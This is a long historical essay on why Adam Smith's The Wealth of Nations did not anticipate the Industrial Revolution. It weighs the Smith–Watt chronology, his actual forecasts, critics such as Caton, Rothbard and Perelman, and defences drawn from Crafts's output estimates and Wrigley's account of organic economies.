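# Adam Smith and the Industrial Revolution He Did Not Predict: What the Case Shows About Forecasting

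## What Smith wrote about machines and the future, and what existed in 1776

Adam Smith (1723–1790) was a Scottish moral philosopher. Economists generally treat his *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations*, published in London on 9 March 1776, as the founding work of their subject. Smith did not predict the Industrial Revolution, and the predictions he did make were about other things. People use his case to show how badly even a very well-informed observer can do at foreseeing a large economic change. In the popular version, he missed the Industrial Revolution even though he worked beside James Watt, the engineer whose steam engine powered it. That version is only partly true, because Smith had left Glasgow before Watt thought of the improvement that made the engine famous.

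The Industrial Revolution was Britain's shift, from roughly 1760 to the middle of the nineteenth century, to mechanised industry that ran increasingly on coal, and to sustained growth. The term did not yet exist in 1776. Smith's book, nearly 1,100 pages in two volumes, is about what makes a nation rich. Much of it is an attack on the trade restrictions and monopolies of the day, and most of it is not about the future. Edwin Cannan, in the *Editor's Introduction* to the 1904 edition, traces an early draft of the book to the lectures that Smith was giving at Glasgow by 1759 at the latest. In those lectures Smith told students that the division of labour, the splitting of work into specialised tasks, was "the great cause of the increase of public opulence". When he revised the book, he warned readers that "the present state of things" meant, for most of the text, how things stood around 1775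 or earlier in the years of writing. So the main argument is older than Watt's invention, and its facts date from the 1760s and early 1770s.

### Watt and Smith at Glasgow

Matt Ridley writes in *We owe our prosperity to 2 men from Glasgow* that Smith's book and Watt's first commercially successful engine appeared in the same week of 1776, and that both men had worked at Glasgow University. That is accurate, and Ridley does not accuse Smith of overlooking anything. But Smith had left Glasgow twelve years before that week in March, and most of the engine's development took place in between.

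| Date | Watt | Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1757 | Sets up a workshop in Glasgow College as its instrument maker | Professor of moral philosophy there |
| Early 1760s | Moves the workshop out of the College | Still professor |
| 1763 | Takes on the repair of the College's model steam engine | In his last year at Glasgow |
| January 1764 | In business in the city | Leaves to tutor the Duke of Buccleuch in France |
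| 1765 | Conceives the separate condenser | In France |
| 1769 | Patents it | At home in Kirkcaldy, writing |
| 1774 | Moves to Birmingham | In London, finishing the book |
| March 1776 | First commercial engine starts work, at a colliery in Tipton | Publishes the book |

Older accounts give slightly different dates, and John Rae's *Life of Adam Smith* (1895) puts the workshop in 1756 and the condenser in 1764. According to David Philip Miller's *The Life and Legend of James Watt* (2019), Watt did only a one-off job for the College in the autumn of 1756, cleaning a bequest of astronomical instruments, and moved in with his tools in the middle of 1757. The usual date for the condenser is May 1765, and *Industrial Revolution*, a guide to Watt's papers, dates the start of serious work on it to around then. Even Rae's earlier date would hardly help the popular story, because Smith left Glasgow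 for good in January 1764. The University of Glasgow archives hold an order for a payment to him dated 10 January 1764, and Hirst's *Adam Smith* (1904) dates his French tour from the same year.

Watt improved a machine that had been in use for half a century. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712, then called a fire engine, pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a spray of cold water condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. The spray also chilled the cylinder, and much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the metal. Watt found that about three quarters of the heat was wasted this way. He added a separate condenser, a second vessel that was always cold. Steam rushed into it when a valve opened, so the cylinder could stay hot. Estimates of the coal this saved range from half to three quarters.

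Watt took eleven years to turn his idea into a working product, largely because nobody could bore a cylinder accurately enough until John Wilkinson did so in 1774. The engine could only pump until 1781, when Watt gave it a mechanism for turning wheels, which allowed it to drive mill machinery. Smith's printers set the first edition at the end of 1775 and the beginning of 1776, so he had finished the text before any Watt engine was in commercial use. The engine that started up in March 1776 was an improved mine pump.

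Smith and Watt did know each other. Miller calls Smith an "important acquaintance" of Watt's from the early 1750s, when the teenage Watt first came to Glasgow and a relative on the faculty introduced him to several of the professors. Both men belonged to the Glasgow Literary Society, which Smith helped to found, according to the University of Glasgow's *Adam Smith (1723–1790)*. Rae goes further and makes Watt's workshop a favourite resort of Smith's. Rae also reports that Watt, in old age, used a sculpture-copying machine of his own invention to carve a small ivory head of Smith. (Rae dates the carving to 1809, though the joke he quotes, about a young artist "just entering his eighty-third year", would fit 1818.)

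Some of the other evidence linking Smith to Watt is weaker. The University of Stirling's *Happy 300th Birthday Adam Smith (and Economics) ((and the world of comfort))* repeats a story that Smith and two other professors spotted Watt's talent and paid for the workshop. Smith was a professor at the College when it took Watt in, but Rae found nothing in the university minutes to show that he had more to do with the decision than his colleagues did. Rae is less careful about a dining club in which, he says, Watt named Smith as a leading figure. He quotes Watt as saying that conversations there gave his mind its "first bias" towards literature and morality. Miller prints the same words from a letter Watt wrote in 1805, but there they describe a different gathering, in a tavern in the early 1750s, and Watt does not list Smith among its members.

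In both versions the conversation was about religion, morals and books. Nothing here shows that Smith and Watt discussed steam. Given the dates, Smith may at most have heard, in his last months at Glasgow, about Watt's struggles with a model engine that barely worked.

### Machines in *The Wealth of Nations*

Smith begins the first chapter of Book I with a pin factory. He writes that an untrained man working alone could perhaps not make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. Smith divides pin-making into about eighteen operations, such as drawing out the wire, straightening it, cutting it and pointing it. In a small workshop he had visited, ten men shared these operations and together made more than 48,000 pins a day. That is 4,800 each, at least 240 times what the lone workman could make. The gain came from the way the men arranged the work. Smith mentions that they were poor and "but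 indifferently accommodated with the necessary machinery", so the workshop is not the picture of early industrialisation that readers sometimes take it for.

A few paragraphs later, Smith turns to machines, as the last of three reasons why the division of labour makes people more productive. The first two are that a worker who repeats one task becomes quicker at it, and that he loses no time moving between tasks. The third is that a worker whose whole attention is on a single simple operation is likely to invent an easier way of doing it. Smith says that many of the machines used in the most finely divided trades were originally "the inventions of common workmen".

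His example is a steam engine. He writes that in the first fire engines, a boy opened and shut the passage between the boiler and the cylinder as the piston rose and fell. One such boy, who wanted to play with his friends, tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the machine and found that the valve then worked by itself. Smith calls this "one of the greatest improvements" anyone had made to the engine. Cannan, in a footnote, judged the story largely mythical and suspected that it came from a misreading of a 1744 engineering textbook. Whether or not the story is true, it is an odd example for a book published in 1776, because Watt's patent was already seven years old and Smith chose an improvement from the early days of Newcomen's engine.

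In this chapter, Smith credits some improvements to workmen, some to people who make machines for a living, and some to "philosophers or men of speculation", who can combine "the powers of the most distant and dissimilar objects". Watt, an instrument maker who read up on the chemistry of heat, fits this description quite well, but Smith names nobody.

In Smith's account, wider markets allow a finer division of labour (the subject of his third chapter), which in turn leads people to invent machines. Machinery is a fairly minor result of this process and does not start it. His scheme has no obvious place for a machine that raises output by bringing in a new source of power. Ridley makes the related argument that exchange and specialisation were necessary for the Industrial Revolution but not sufficient. Earlier commercial societies had both, but they lacked a cheap way to turn heat into work,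 and only a few of their people grew rich.

Smith does not mention Watt or the condenser, and he never suggests that steam might drive a factory. Nor does he discuss the spinning machines that Richard Arkwright and James Hargreaves patented in 1769 and 1770. He does mention Carron, the ironworks near Falkirk whose founder, John Roebuck, was Watt's first major backer. *Adam Smith and the Pin Factory* (Kay, 2019) reports that one visitor of the time called it the largest industrial premises in Europe. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Carron appears in a passage about Scottish wages, in a short list of places where the demand for labour had recently risen. Smith did notice some technical progress. He reckoned that the price of a watch might have fallen by 95% in a century, a claim that *Adam Smith's Watch-Making Example* (Conversable Economist, 2016) highlights.

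### The forecasts Smith did make

Smith never wrote that machines would do little more for Britain than they were doing in 1776, so his failure to mention the coming Industrial Revolution is an omission rather than a false prediction. The closest he comes to a ceiling on growth is the stationary state, in which an economy has reached its limits and stops growing, and he sets no date for it. We can't tell from this omission how likely he would have thought it in 1776 that steam would transform manufacturing. He might have said it was unlikely, or he might never have considered it.

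Smith said nothing about the Industrial Revolution, so the popular story that he was wrong about it is mistaken. Judging how good a forecaster he was requires looking at the predictions he did make.

In Book I, chapter 8, Smith writes that the inhabitants of Great Britain, and of most other European countries, are "not supposed to double in less than five hundred years". That implies growth of about 0.14% a year. The first census, in 1801, counted roughly 10.5 million people in Great Britain, and the 1851 census counted roughly 20.8 million. The population had doubled in fifty years, growing at about ten times Smith's rate. Counting from 1776, the doubling took around sixty years.

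Smith's phrase "not supposed to" reports a common opinion, and he may have meant it only as an estimate of population growth at the time. Britain had no census, and in the 1770s the well-known writer Richard Price was arguing that England's population was falling. But it was a poor estimate even as that, since England's population had been growing several times faster since the middle of the century. Of Smith's errors, this one is the most closely related to the Industrial Revolution. In the same passage he calls population growth the "most decisive mark of the prosperity of any country", so by his own measure he badly underestimated how prosperous Britain was becoming.

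His forecast about trade was bolder. He writes in Book IV, chapter 2, that expecting Britain ever to restore the freedom of trade entirely is "as absurd as to expect" an Oceana or a Utopia there (Oceana was James Harrington's ideal commonwealth of 1656). Seventy years later, in 1846, Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain. It repealed the main Navigation Acts in 1849, and after Gladstone's budget of 1860 only 48 articles still paid customs duty, most of them to raise revenue. The word "entirely" seems too weak a defense of the forecast, because Smith himself had no objection to moderate duties that raised money without protecting anybody, and by that standard Britain came very close to what he had called absurd.

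Smith thought that public prejudice stood in the way of free trade, but that the private interests of manufacturers were a far stronger obstacle. That was a sound reading of the politics in 1776. By the 1840s, however, the manufacturers had changed sides. The campaign against the Corn Laws was based in Manchester, among cotton manufacturers who wanted cheap bread for their workers and open markets for their cloth. Smith had assumed that manufacturers would keep opposing free trade, but the growth of industry, which he did not foresee, helped change their position.

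Smith did much better on America. In Book IV, chapter 7, he proposes that the colonies send members to Parliament in proportion to the taxes they pay. If they did, he thought, America might contribute more tax than Britain in "little more than a century, perhaps", and the seat of the empire would naturally move across the Atlantic. The union never happened, and Congress declared independence four months after the book came out, so his forecast about the capital was never tested. His estimate of American growth held up well. The United States passed the United Kingdom in population in the 1850s and, on the economist Angus Maddison's figures, in total output in the early 1870s. Smith knew that the colonial population was doubling every twenty or twenty-five years, and he was willing to project that rate forward a century and accept the result. He also thought the new state the colonists were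 planning was "very likely" to become one of the greatest and most formidable in the world.

Smith was less accurate about the next few months. Cannan noticed that the first edition calls the American troubles "the late disturbances", as though they were over or would be by the time people read the book. Smith changed "late" to "present" in the second edition, of 1778, and the war continued until 1783.

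## The case that Smith overlooked what others could see

Smith's silence about industry counts against him only if signs of industrial change were visible in the 1770s. Several critics think many were, though they disagree about whether he missed them or left them out on purpose.

### Caton on falling prices

In *The Preindustrial Economics of Adam Smith* (1985), the political theorist Hiram Caton argues that Smith does not recognise industrial production at all. He also argues that Smith's theory of price omits the basic feature of industrial markets, that technology keeps lowering unit prices.

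Suppose that ten hand spinners earn £5 a week between them and make 100 pounds of yarn. Labour then costs a shilling, or 12 pence, per pound of yarn. Their employer buys machines that cost £2 a week in upkeep and interest, and the same ten people now make 1,000 pounds. Labour and machines together cost about 1.7 pence per pound. The employer has to cut the price to sell ten times as much yarn, and competition from rivals with the same machines also forces it down. If a better machine doubles output ten years later, the cost roughly halves again. Smith held that the market price of a good tends towards its "natural price", which just covers the ordinary rates of wages, profit and rent. In this example the natural price is itself falling fast, so a theory of how prices settle leaves out most of what is happening.

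Caton's charge goes too far as a description of *The Wealth of Nations*. At the end of Book I, Smith writes that improvement tends "to diminish gradually the real price of almost all manufactures", and the first cause he gives is better machinery. The same passage includes his estimate that watches had become 95% cheaper. The charge is partly right, because Smith thought the fall was gradual and did not build it into his theory of price. He could find no comparable fall in cloth-making over the previous century. The kind of collapse Caton has in mind reached textiles about ten years after Smith published. Fine cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings a pound in 1786 to under 7 shillings in 1807.

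Caton cites in support four early critics of Smith, whose best-known works on the subject all came out after Smith died in July 1790. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, presented his *Report on Manufactures* in December 1791 and pointed to the English cotton mill as an invention of the last twenty years. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, who thought Smith gave the division of labour too much credit and machines too little, published his *Traité d'économie politique* in 1803. Say also admired Smith, and *Adam Smith's Role in the French Revolution* quotes his statement in that book that there was no political economy before Smith. Friedrich List's *National System of Political Economy* came out in 1841.

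Andrew Ure, who praised the factory system in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835), gives this case weak support. He thought the pin example had become misleading by the 1830s, but he also wrote that Smith was "properly led" to put the division of labour first, because automatic machinery was hardly known when Smith wrote.

### Rothbard's list

The economist Murray Rothbard, who disliked almost everything about Smith's economics, is much harsher. In *The Celebrated Adam Smith* (1995), he writes that Smith apparently had "no inkling" of the Industrial Revolution around him, though he was friendly with John Roebuck of the Carron ironworks and knew Watt. Rothbard lists what Smith left out: the canal boom of the 1760s, cotton textiles, pottery, new brewing methods, and the drop in travel costs that turnpikes brought.

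Parts of this list are wrong. Rothbard says that Smith showed no sign of knowing that Carron existed, but Smith names it in his passage on Scottish wages. Smith also calls good roads, canals and navigable rivers "the greatest of all improvements" because they make transport cheaper. Rothbard is more convincing on cotton, whose growth Smith never discusses. His point about the pins is also fair. Smith's eighteen operations match the French *Encyclopédie* of 1755, while English pin-makers more commonly used about 25, which suggests that some of Smith's picture of manufacturing came from books.

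### Perelman, Kennedy and the pin workshop

Michael Perelman, an economist at California State University, Chico, makes an accusation incompatible with Rothbard's, that Smith knew about large-scale industry and kept it out of the book. *'Invisible Handcuffs'?* (2007), a post on the blog *Adam Smith's Lost Legacy*, quotes him as writing that Smith "eliminated any discussion of modern industry" to offer a vision of freedom. *The Fraud of Adam Smith's Pin Factory* (Perelman, 2014) sets out the full case. Smith himself called pin-making "a very trifling manufacture". Unlike Carron, with its rich founder and its mass of labourers, a workshop of ten poor men suits a harmonious society of small traders in which a worker might one day own a business. Perelman quotes the economic historian John Clapham, who wished in 1913 that Smith had gone the "few miles" from Kirkcaldy to watch Carron boring its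 guns.

Gavin Kennedy, the economist who wrote the blog, replied in *Did Adam Smith Ignore a Steam-Driven Pin Factory?* that there was little large industry in the 1760s and 1770s. Most steam engines were crude Newcomen machines that pumped water out of coal pits. Smith did know Carron, and he took the politician Edmund Burke to see it.

The last of these points is weak, since Burke visited Smith in Scotland in 1784 and 1785, long after the first edition. Clapham's geography is also weak, since Carron is about 25 miles from Kirkcaldy. But Smith gave his own reason for choosing a trifling trade. He wrote that a great manufacture has too many workers to fit into one building, so a visitor rarely sees more than one branch of the work at a time. In a small workshop, a visitor can see the whole division of labour. That is a sensible reason for a teacher, and it makes Perelman's explanation less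 necessary.

Perelman also relies on a 1772 letter in which the philosopher David Hume told Smith that the Carron company was "reeling" and that it employed nearly 10,000 people, and asked whether such events affected Smith's theory. The letter shows that Smith's closest friend thought a big industrial firm was relevant to the book. However, Hume was writing during a banking crisis and asking about credit and bankruptcies, which Smith discussed at length in his account of the failed Ayr Bank.

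Perelman says Smith also ignored a works at Warmley, near Bristol, where William Champion made brass, zinc and, according to Bristol Museums, pins. Perelman at first called it a "steam run pin factory". Kennedy said this would be remarkable and asked for details. Perelman sent him a passage by Arthur Young, whose account of touring southern England was in its third edition by 1772. Young watched workers cast brass into plates, cut it into strips and draw it into wire. Water drove the machinery, and a "prodigious fire engine" raised the water. Girls then pointed and headed the pins on little foot-operated machines. In the comments on *More on Steam-Driven Pin Making in the 1770s* (2011), a reader objected that the engine only kept up the water supply and that the pin-making itself was much as Smith described it. Kennedy shared these doubts.

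The diary of Reinhold Angerstein, a Swedish steel official, supports Perelman better than Young's evidence does. Angerstein visited Warmley in 1754, and Woolrich (1971) prints an extract in which he describes the engine. It lifted water 18 feet into a reservoir. The water ran down over the wheels and back to the engine, which pumped it up again. On this account, coal was driving the mill through the pumped water nine years before Smith lectured on pins. Kennedy was right that engines were mostly pumps, but the pump at Warmley powered a factory.

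It had not transformed the making of pins. Young reports that each girl pointed and headed a pound and a half of pins a day, while Smith's ten men made twelve pounds, or 1.2 pounds each, and did every step from drawing out the wire. Warmley was also not obviously the future of British industry. According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, the engine cost £2,000 to build, Champion went bankrupt, and the works were up for auction in 1769.

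Perelman is more persuasive about what Smith knew than about why he left it out. In a lecture of March 1763, Smith told his students that if they asked about the machines in the "new works" at Sheffield, Manchester or Birmingham, they would hear that some common workman had invented them. In an early draft of the book, he wrote that the fire engine used "a power in nature which had never before been thought of". The published version keeps the engine but drops that phrase and focuses on the boy with the string. In 1779 he told Lord Carlisle that centuries would pass before most Irish manufactures could rival England's, partly because Ireland lacked coal and wood, which were "essentially necessary to the progress of Great Manufactures".

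Perelman asks why this point about coal is missing from a book that Smith had published three years earlier. Part of it is there, in Book V, chapter 2, where Smith observes that manufactures throughout Great Britain had stayed mainly in the coal counties, and that makers of glass and metals could not do without coal. But his main explanation is that workers need to keep warm, so cheap fuel means cheap labour, and he does not refer to coal as a source of power in explaining the pattern.

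Perelman suggests that Smith wanted to hide what industrial work did to people. This is harder to believe, because Smith says in Book V that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations becomes "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be. When a reader brought up this passage, Perelman answered that Smith was thinking about recruits for a militia. Smith does worry there about courage in war, but the passage belongs to his discussion of education and also covers the worker's judgement and private life.

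### The later editions

Smith could have corrected the omission in the four later editions he published, the last in 1789. By then there was far more to see. A Watt engine began driving a cotton mill at Papplewick in Nottinghamshire in 1785, and the Glasgow merchant Patrick Colquhoun counted 143 water-powered cotton mills in Britain in 1788.

Smith's only large revision was the third edition, of 1784. According to Cannan's *Editor's Introduction*, he added a history of Britain's trading companies, a chapter called "Conclusion of the Mercantile System", and new passages on the restrictions on French trade, the subsidies for herring and corn, and drawbacks (refunds of duty on goods that merchants re-exported). These additions describe things as they stood in 1783 and early 1784. In the 1786 edition he said he had made "no alterations of any kind", and the 1789 edition has few changes beyond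 corrected misprints and some new ones.

Manioudis and Yiardoglou (2026), following Rae, point out in *Adam Smith's Wealth of Nations and Economic History* that most of the new material came from Smith's job as a commissioner of customs in Edinburgh, which he had taken up in 1778. They view Smith favourably as an observer and regard *The Wealth of Nations* as a valuable record of the late eighteenth century.

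A little of what he added does concern machinery. In the new chapter, the eighth of Book IV, Smith remarks that once manufacturing has advanced far enough, making the "instruments of trade" becomes a set of important manufactures. His example is the wool card, a hand tool for combing fibres. He also calls coal an instrument of trade when he discusses the duty on exporting it. He describes a law of 1774 that fined people £200 for exporting the "utensils" of the cotton, linen, woollen and silk trades. Parliament had passed it because British manufacturers thought their equipment was worth keeping from foreigners. Smith treats the law as another example of the manufacturers' desire for monopoly.

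Smith also says in this chapter that one weaver needs three or four spinners to keep him busy, and that the spinners are poor women, scattered about the country "without support or protection". He is writing about linen, and for linen this was still accurate in 1784, because nobody patented a machine for spinning flax until 1787. But cotton spinners had been working in water-powered mills since 1771. Smith mentions cotton in the chapter as a raw material that could be imported duty-free, but he doesn't discuss what was happening to it afterwards.

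Smith's history of the trading companies comes closer to a prediction. He argues that directors who manage other people's money will be careless with it, and that without a monopoly a joint-stock company can succeed only in businesses it can reduce to a routine, such as banking, insurance, canals and water supply. The finance professor Yueran Ma criticizes Smith more mildly than the other critics do, saying in *What Adam Smith Didn't Foresee About Capitalism* (2026) that he did not expect large firms to prevail. The thousand largest businesses in the United States now account for about half of the country's gross output. Smith was wrong about large firms, but most early cotton mills belonged to individuals and partnerships, so this mistake does not explain why he passed over them.

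Smith's silence about industrialization is harder to excuse in the 1784 and 1789 editions of *The Wealth of Nations* than in the first edition of 1776. Still, he was about sixty, had a full-time job, and was adding to the parts of the book that the job had taught him about. He seems not to have re-examined British manufacturing, so his silence probably doesn't mean he saw nothing new in it. The later editions are evidence that he overlooked changes in the 1780s, but they are very weak evidence of what he could have foreseen when he first wrote the book.

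### Who noticed, and who predicted

Many people noticed the machines. Angerstein recorded what the Warmley engine cost and how much coal it burned, and Young told his readers that Warmley was well worth seeing. Neither of them drew any conclusion about the future of the economy when describing it.

Matthew Boulton, the Birmingham manufacturer who became Watt's partner, had a commercial reason to think ahead. In 1769 he turned down an offer to make Watt's engine for three English counties, and told Watt that it would be worth his while to make it "for all the world". On 22 March 1776, thirteen days after Smith's book came out, he told the writer James Boswell that he sold "what all the world desires to have", meaning power. Both remarks are about demand for a product. He made a more definite forecast, and a good one, in 1781, when he said that the mines of Cornwall would not be enough and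 that the best market for more engines would be mills. Watt was less sure. During the 1780s he asked Boulton not to look for orders from cotton mills in Manchester, because so many mills were being built on good streams that he expected the trade to be overdone soon.

Erasmus Darwin, a physician and a friend of both men, made the boldest technical prediction. In *The Botanic Garden* he wrote that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car", and perhaps carry chariots through the air. Steamboats and railways followed within forty years. But that part of the poem came out in 1791, after Smith's death, and in it Darwin predicted new vehicles but said nothing about output, wages or population.

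The critics' strongest evidence probably comes from Josiah Tucker, a clergyman who wrote on trade. In *Instructions for Travellers* (1757) he reported that almost every master manufacturer in Birmingham, Wolverhampton and Sheffield had a new invention of his own. He argued that labour-saving machines made goods "prodigiously" cheaper and that more people found work as a result, since lower prices brought in more buyers. This is close to the account of prices that Caton finds missing in Smith, and Tucker published it nineteen years before *The Wealth of Nations*.

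In his *Four Tracts* of 1774, Tucker asked who could set bounds to future progress in farming and manufactures, and suggested that his generation had "just got within the Threshold" of useful discoveries. This falls well short of predicting the Industrial Revolution, because he gave no date or rate of growth and did not single out steam. But he expected improvement on a scale that Smith never discussed, and he had no better evidence for it than Smith did.

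## The case that little was visible and the outcome could not be predicted

Smith's defenders make three different arguments. The first is that there was hardly any Industrial Revolution to see in 1776. The second is that Smith did see the technical progress of his day, but in trades that historians now tend to skip. The third, and most ambitious, is that he had good reasons to expect growth to run out, so even an excellent reasoner would have got the future wrong.

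### How much there was to see

Kennedy (2005) says in *What Industrial Revolution?* that Smith showed no sign of knowing where the changes around him were leading, and he believes that nobody else knew either. Smith taught that societies pass through four stages: hunting, herding, farming and commerce. According to Kennedy, a fifth, capitalist stage was only starting to appear, "timidly" in England and less so in Scotland. He adds that Watt himself did not know where his tinkering at Glasgow would lead.

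Kennedy is probably right about Watt in the early 1760s, but he slightly overstates the case about everyone else, given what Tucker published in 1774. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, disagrees more strongly and calls it plainly false that contemporaries were unaware of the Industrial Revolution. But his witnesses wrote decades after Smith's first edition. Colquhoun, who had counted the cotton mills in 1788, wrote in 1814 that the progress of manufactures over the last thirty years "exceeds all credibility", and the mill owner Robert Owen wrote something similar in 1815. Even the period Colquhoun describes begins in 1784, eight years after Smith's first edition. Mokyr also accepts that in 1815 nobody could tell whether the progress would last.

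Horsepower figures give a better idea of what an observer could have noticed. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Nicholas Crafts, 2003) gives the horsepower installed in Britain in 1760, 1800 and 1830, but not in 1776. The second column below is therefore an estimate, based on each kind of power growing at a steady rate between 1760 and 1800.

| Horsepower | 1760 | 1776 (interpolated) | 1800 | 1830 |
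|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 5,000 | about 11,000 | 35,000 | 160,000 |
| Water | 70,000 | about 87,000 | 120,000 | 160,000 |
| Wind | 10,000 | about 12,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |

When Smith published, steam supplied about a tenth of this power, nearly all of it for pumping. In 1800 it supplied only a fifth, and Boulton and Watt's engines produced roughly a third of that. Most of the rest came from Newcomen engines. Steam caught up with water in about 1830.

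Crafts also estimates how much steam added to the growth of output per worker, counting both the extra engines and the falling cost of running them. He gets 0.01 percentage points a year for 1760–1800 and 0.02 for 1800–1830. The peak, 0.38 points including railways, came in 1850–1870, about a century after Watt's patent. Growth from steam came late partly because steam power stayed expensive. In a typical Lancashire textile mill, one horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. It became much cheaper only after engineers learned to make reliable high-pressure boilers in the 1840s.

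Cotton was small too. Crafts estimated in 1985 that it accounted for less than 3% of the value added by British industry in 1770 and about 17% in 1801, a rise from under 1% of national income to about 4%. In 1770 the woollen industry was more than ten times as large as cotton.

Historians have also sharply lowered their estimates of growth in output per head. Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole calculated in 1962 that British output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831. Crafts's figures of 1985 imply only 29%. The historian E. A. Wrigley explains in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (2003) that estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century have hardly changed, so if growth was slower, the economy of Smith's time must have been larger than Deane and Cole had supposed, by about 60% in 1760.

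The slower estimates help Smith because they remove most of the acceleration he is supposed to have missed. On Crafts's figures, output per head grew by 0.31% a year from 1700 to 1760 and by 0.01% a year from 1760 to 1780. Even with modern national accounts, Smith would have seen that growth per head had almost stopped as he wrote. Deane and Cole dated the acceleration to after 1785, so on their figures it came too late for the first edition but not for the edition of 1789. On Crafts's figures there was little acceleration to see even then, because growth per head from 1780 to 1801 was 0.35% a year, barely faster than from 1700 to 1760.

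This defence relies on national averages, which can hide a revolution. Wrigley illustrates this with an example from Mokyr. If a modern sector makes up a tenth of the economy and grows at 4% a year while everything else grows at 1%, it needs 74 years to become as large as the rest. Even then, the whole economy is growing at only 2.5%. British cotton output rose more than twentyfold between 1770 and 1815 with little effect on the national average. The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson have also argued that the revised figures are too low because they miss fast-improving trades that left poor records, such as glass and pottery.

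Someone who visited the right mills could have learned things that no national total would have shown. There were very few such mills in 1776, so Kennedy's defence works well for that year, but it works less well for the later editions.

### The progress Smith did see

Smith's favourite example of technical progress was the watch. He wrote that a better movement than one costing twenty pounds in the middle of the previous century "may now perhaps be had for twenty shillings", a 95% fall in price. He said the metal goods of Birmingham and Sheffield had also become much cheaper, though by less than watches, and that workmen elsewhere in Europe often admitted they could not make goods of equal quality for double or even triple the price.

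Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, checked the claim about watches using records from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. Thieves often stole watches, and the owners stated in court what the watches were worth. Kelly and Ó Gráda collected these values from more than 3,200 trials between 1685 and 1810, converted them to 1750 prices, and fitted a trend to the years from 1710, when the records become plentiful.

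The real price of a silver watch fell by 1.3% a year, or about three quarters over a century. The average price fell from around £6 in 1710 to around £2 by 1809. Gold watches became cheaper at the same rate.

That is probably an underestimate. Victims of theft generally had to bring their own prosecutions, and as watches got cheaper, owners of the cheapest ones may have stopped bothering. Watches also got better. If a watch that was better than three quarters of those on sale in the 1710s was as good as a middling one in the 1770s, the price of a given quality fell by 2% a year, or 87% over a century. Kelly and Ó Gráda did not measure this change in quality, but chose an assumption that seemed cautious. They conclude that Smith exaggerated, though perhaps not enormously.

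Smith may have exaggerated even less than they think. He was comparing his own time with "about the middle of the last century", or around 1650, so a 95% fall over those 125 years requires a decline of 2.4% a year. They assume the fall took one century, which requires about 3%. Their own estimate of 2% a year would produce a 92% fall over 125 years. However, the Old Bailey records contain almost no evidence for the first half of that period, when the invention of the balance spring first made watches accurate enough to be useful.

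Watchmaking was a good choice of example. Kelly and Ó Gráda cite estimates that labour productivity in British industry as a whole grew by between 0.26% and 0.63% a year in the later eighteenth century, so watchmakers' productivity was growing at least twice as fast. They had machines for cutting gear wheels, better steel for springs, and an extreme division of labour. A Coventry watchmaker in 1817 counted 102 branches of the trade. By then England had been making about 200,000 watches a year for decades, nearly half of Europe's output.

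This shows that Smith did notice technology, and it weakens Kennedy's argument that he had little to see. But he could not have learned much from watches about what was coming. The trade improved through better tools and finer specialisation, as one would expect from his theory, without needing a new source of power. By the 1820s the English industry had run out of improvements and was losing to cheap imports from the Continent.

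His examples from cloth-making are worse. In the same chapter, as Conversable Economist quotes it, Smith lists three "very capital improvements" in woollen machinery since the late Middle Ages: the spinning wheel, some machines for winding yarn and setting up the loom, and the fulling mill, which thickens cloth. By 1776, all of these had been saving labour for generations. He leaves out Hargreaves's jenny, which let one person spin many threads at once and had only just started to save labour.

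### Why growth was supposed to end

Wrigley's argument would excuse Smith even if he had known every mill in Lancashire. Wrigley calls an economy organic if almost all its materials and energy come from plants and animals, and therefore from land. Every economy before the Industrial Revolution was organic. Land supplied food for people, fodder for horses and oxen, wood for heating, and the wool, flax, leather and timber that manufacturers used. Even metals depended on land, because smelting ore took charcoal made from wood. Wind and water added a little power.

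Land growing trees for fuel could not also grow wheat, so any large expansion of one use took land away from another. Once a growing economy was using all the good land, people had to farm worse land or work the good land harder. Each extra worker and each extra pound of capital then produced less than the one before. Wages and profits fell, people had less reason to invest, and the economy approached the stationary state, in which growth stops.

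By Wrigley's figures, plants capture only 0.1 to 0.4 percent of the sunlight that reaches them, and the most energy that people could in theory have got from plants across the whole United Kingdom in a year was equivalent to about 40 million tons of coal. Much of that energy could not be obtained in practice.

Coal is the remains of plants that grew over millions of years, so burning it does not require land to grow fuel. In the early nineteenth century British mines were already producing over 20 million tonnes a year. Each tonne a year replaced the wood from roughly a hectare of woodland, so supplying the same heat with wood would have taken a forest nearly as large as Great Britain. At first coal only replaced wood as a source of heat. The steam engine then allowed it to replace muscle as well, and production could keep growing without a proportional increase in land.

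Wrigley finds the older view in Smith's chapter on profits. Smith describes a country that has acquired the "full complement of riches" that its soil, climate and situation allow. Such a country could advance no further, and both wages and profits would probably be very low. He thought Holland was approaching this limit. The Dutch government could borrow at 2% and the English government at 3%, which Smith took as a sign that Holland had fewer profitable investments left.

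Holland was also a sensible comparison for England. In the 1670s about 40% of the Dutch labour force worked in agriculture, and England reached a similar share by 1800. But the Dutch had stalled by then. The share of their population living in towns of at least 5,000 people fell from 33.9% in 1700 to 29.5% in 1800. The most successful commercial economy Smith could study seemed to be nearing its limit, and he expected Britain to follow it eventually.

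In *Classical Economics and the Limits to Growth* (2011), Wrigley says that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo had an "excellent reason" for dismissing prolonged growth. In *The classical economists* (2016), he says that all three explicitly rejected the possibility of continuing exponential growth. If that is right, Smith's theory gave him grounds for ruling out the growth that followed.

This seems to me to credit Smith with more than he wrote.

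The detailed argument about worse and worse land comes from Malthus and Ricardo, in 1815 and 1817, and the account in terms of energy is Wrigley's. Smith explained falling profits mainly by competition between growing amounts of capital. He believed there was a limit to a country's wealth but did not know how high it was, and soon after the passage on the full complement of riches he wrote that "perhaps no country has ever yet arrived at this degree of opulence".

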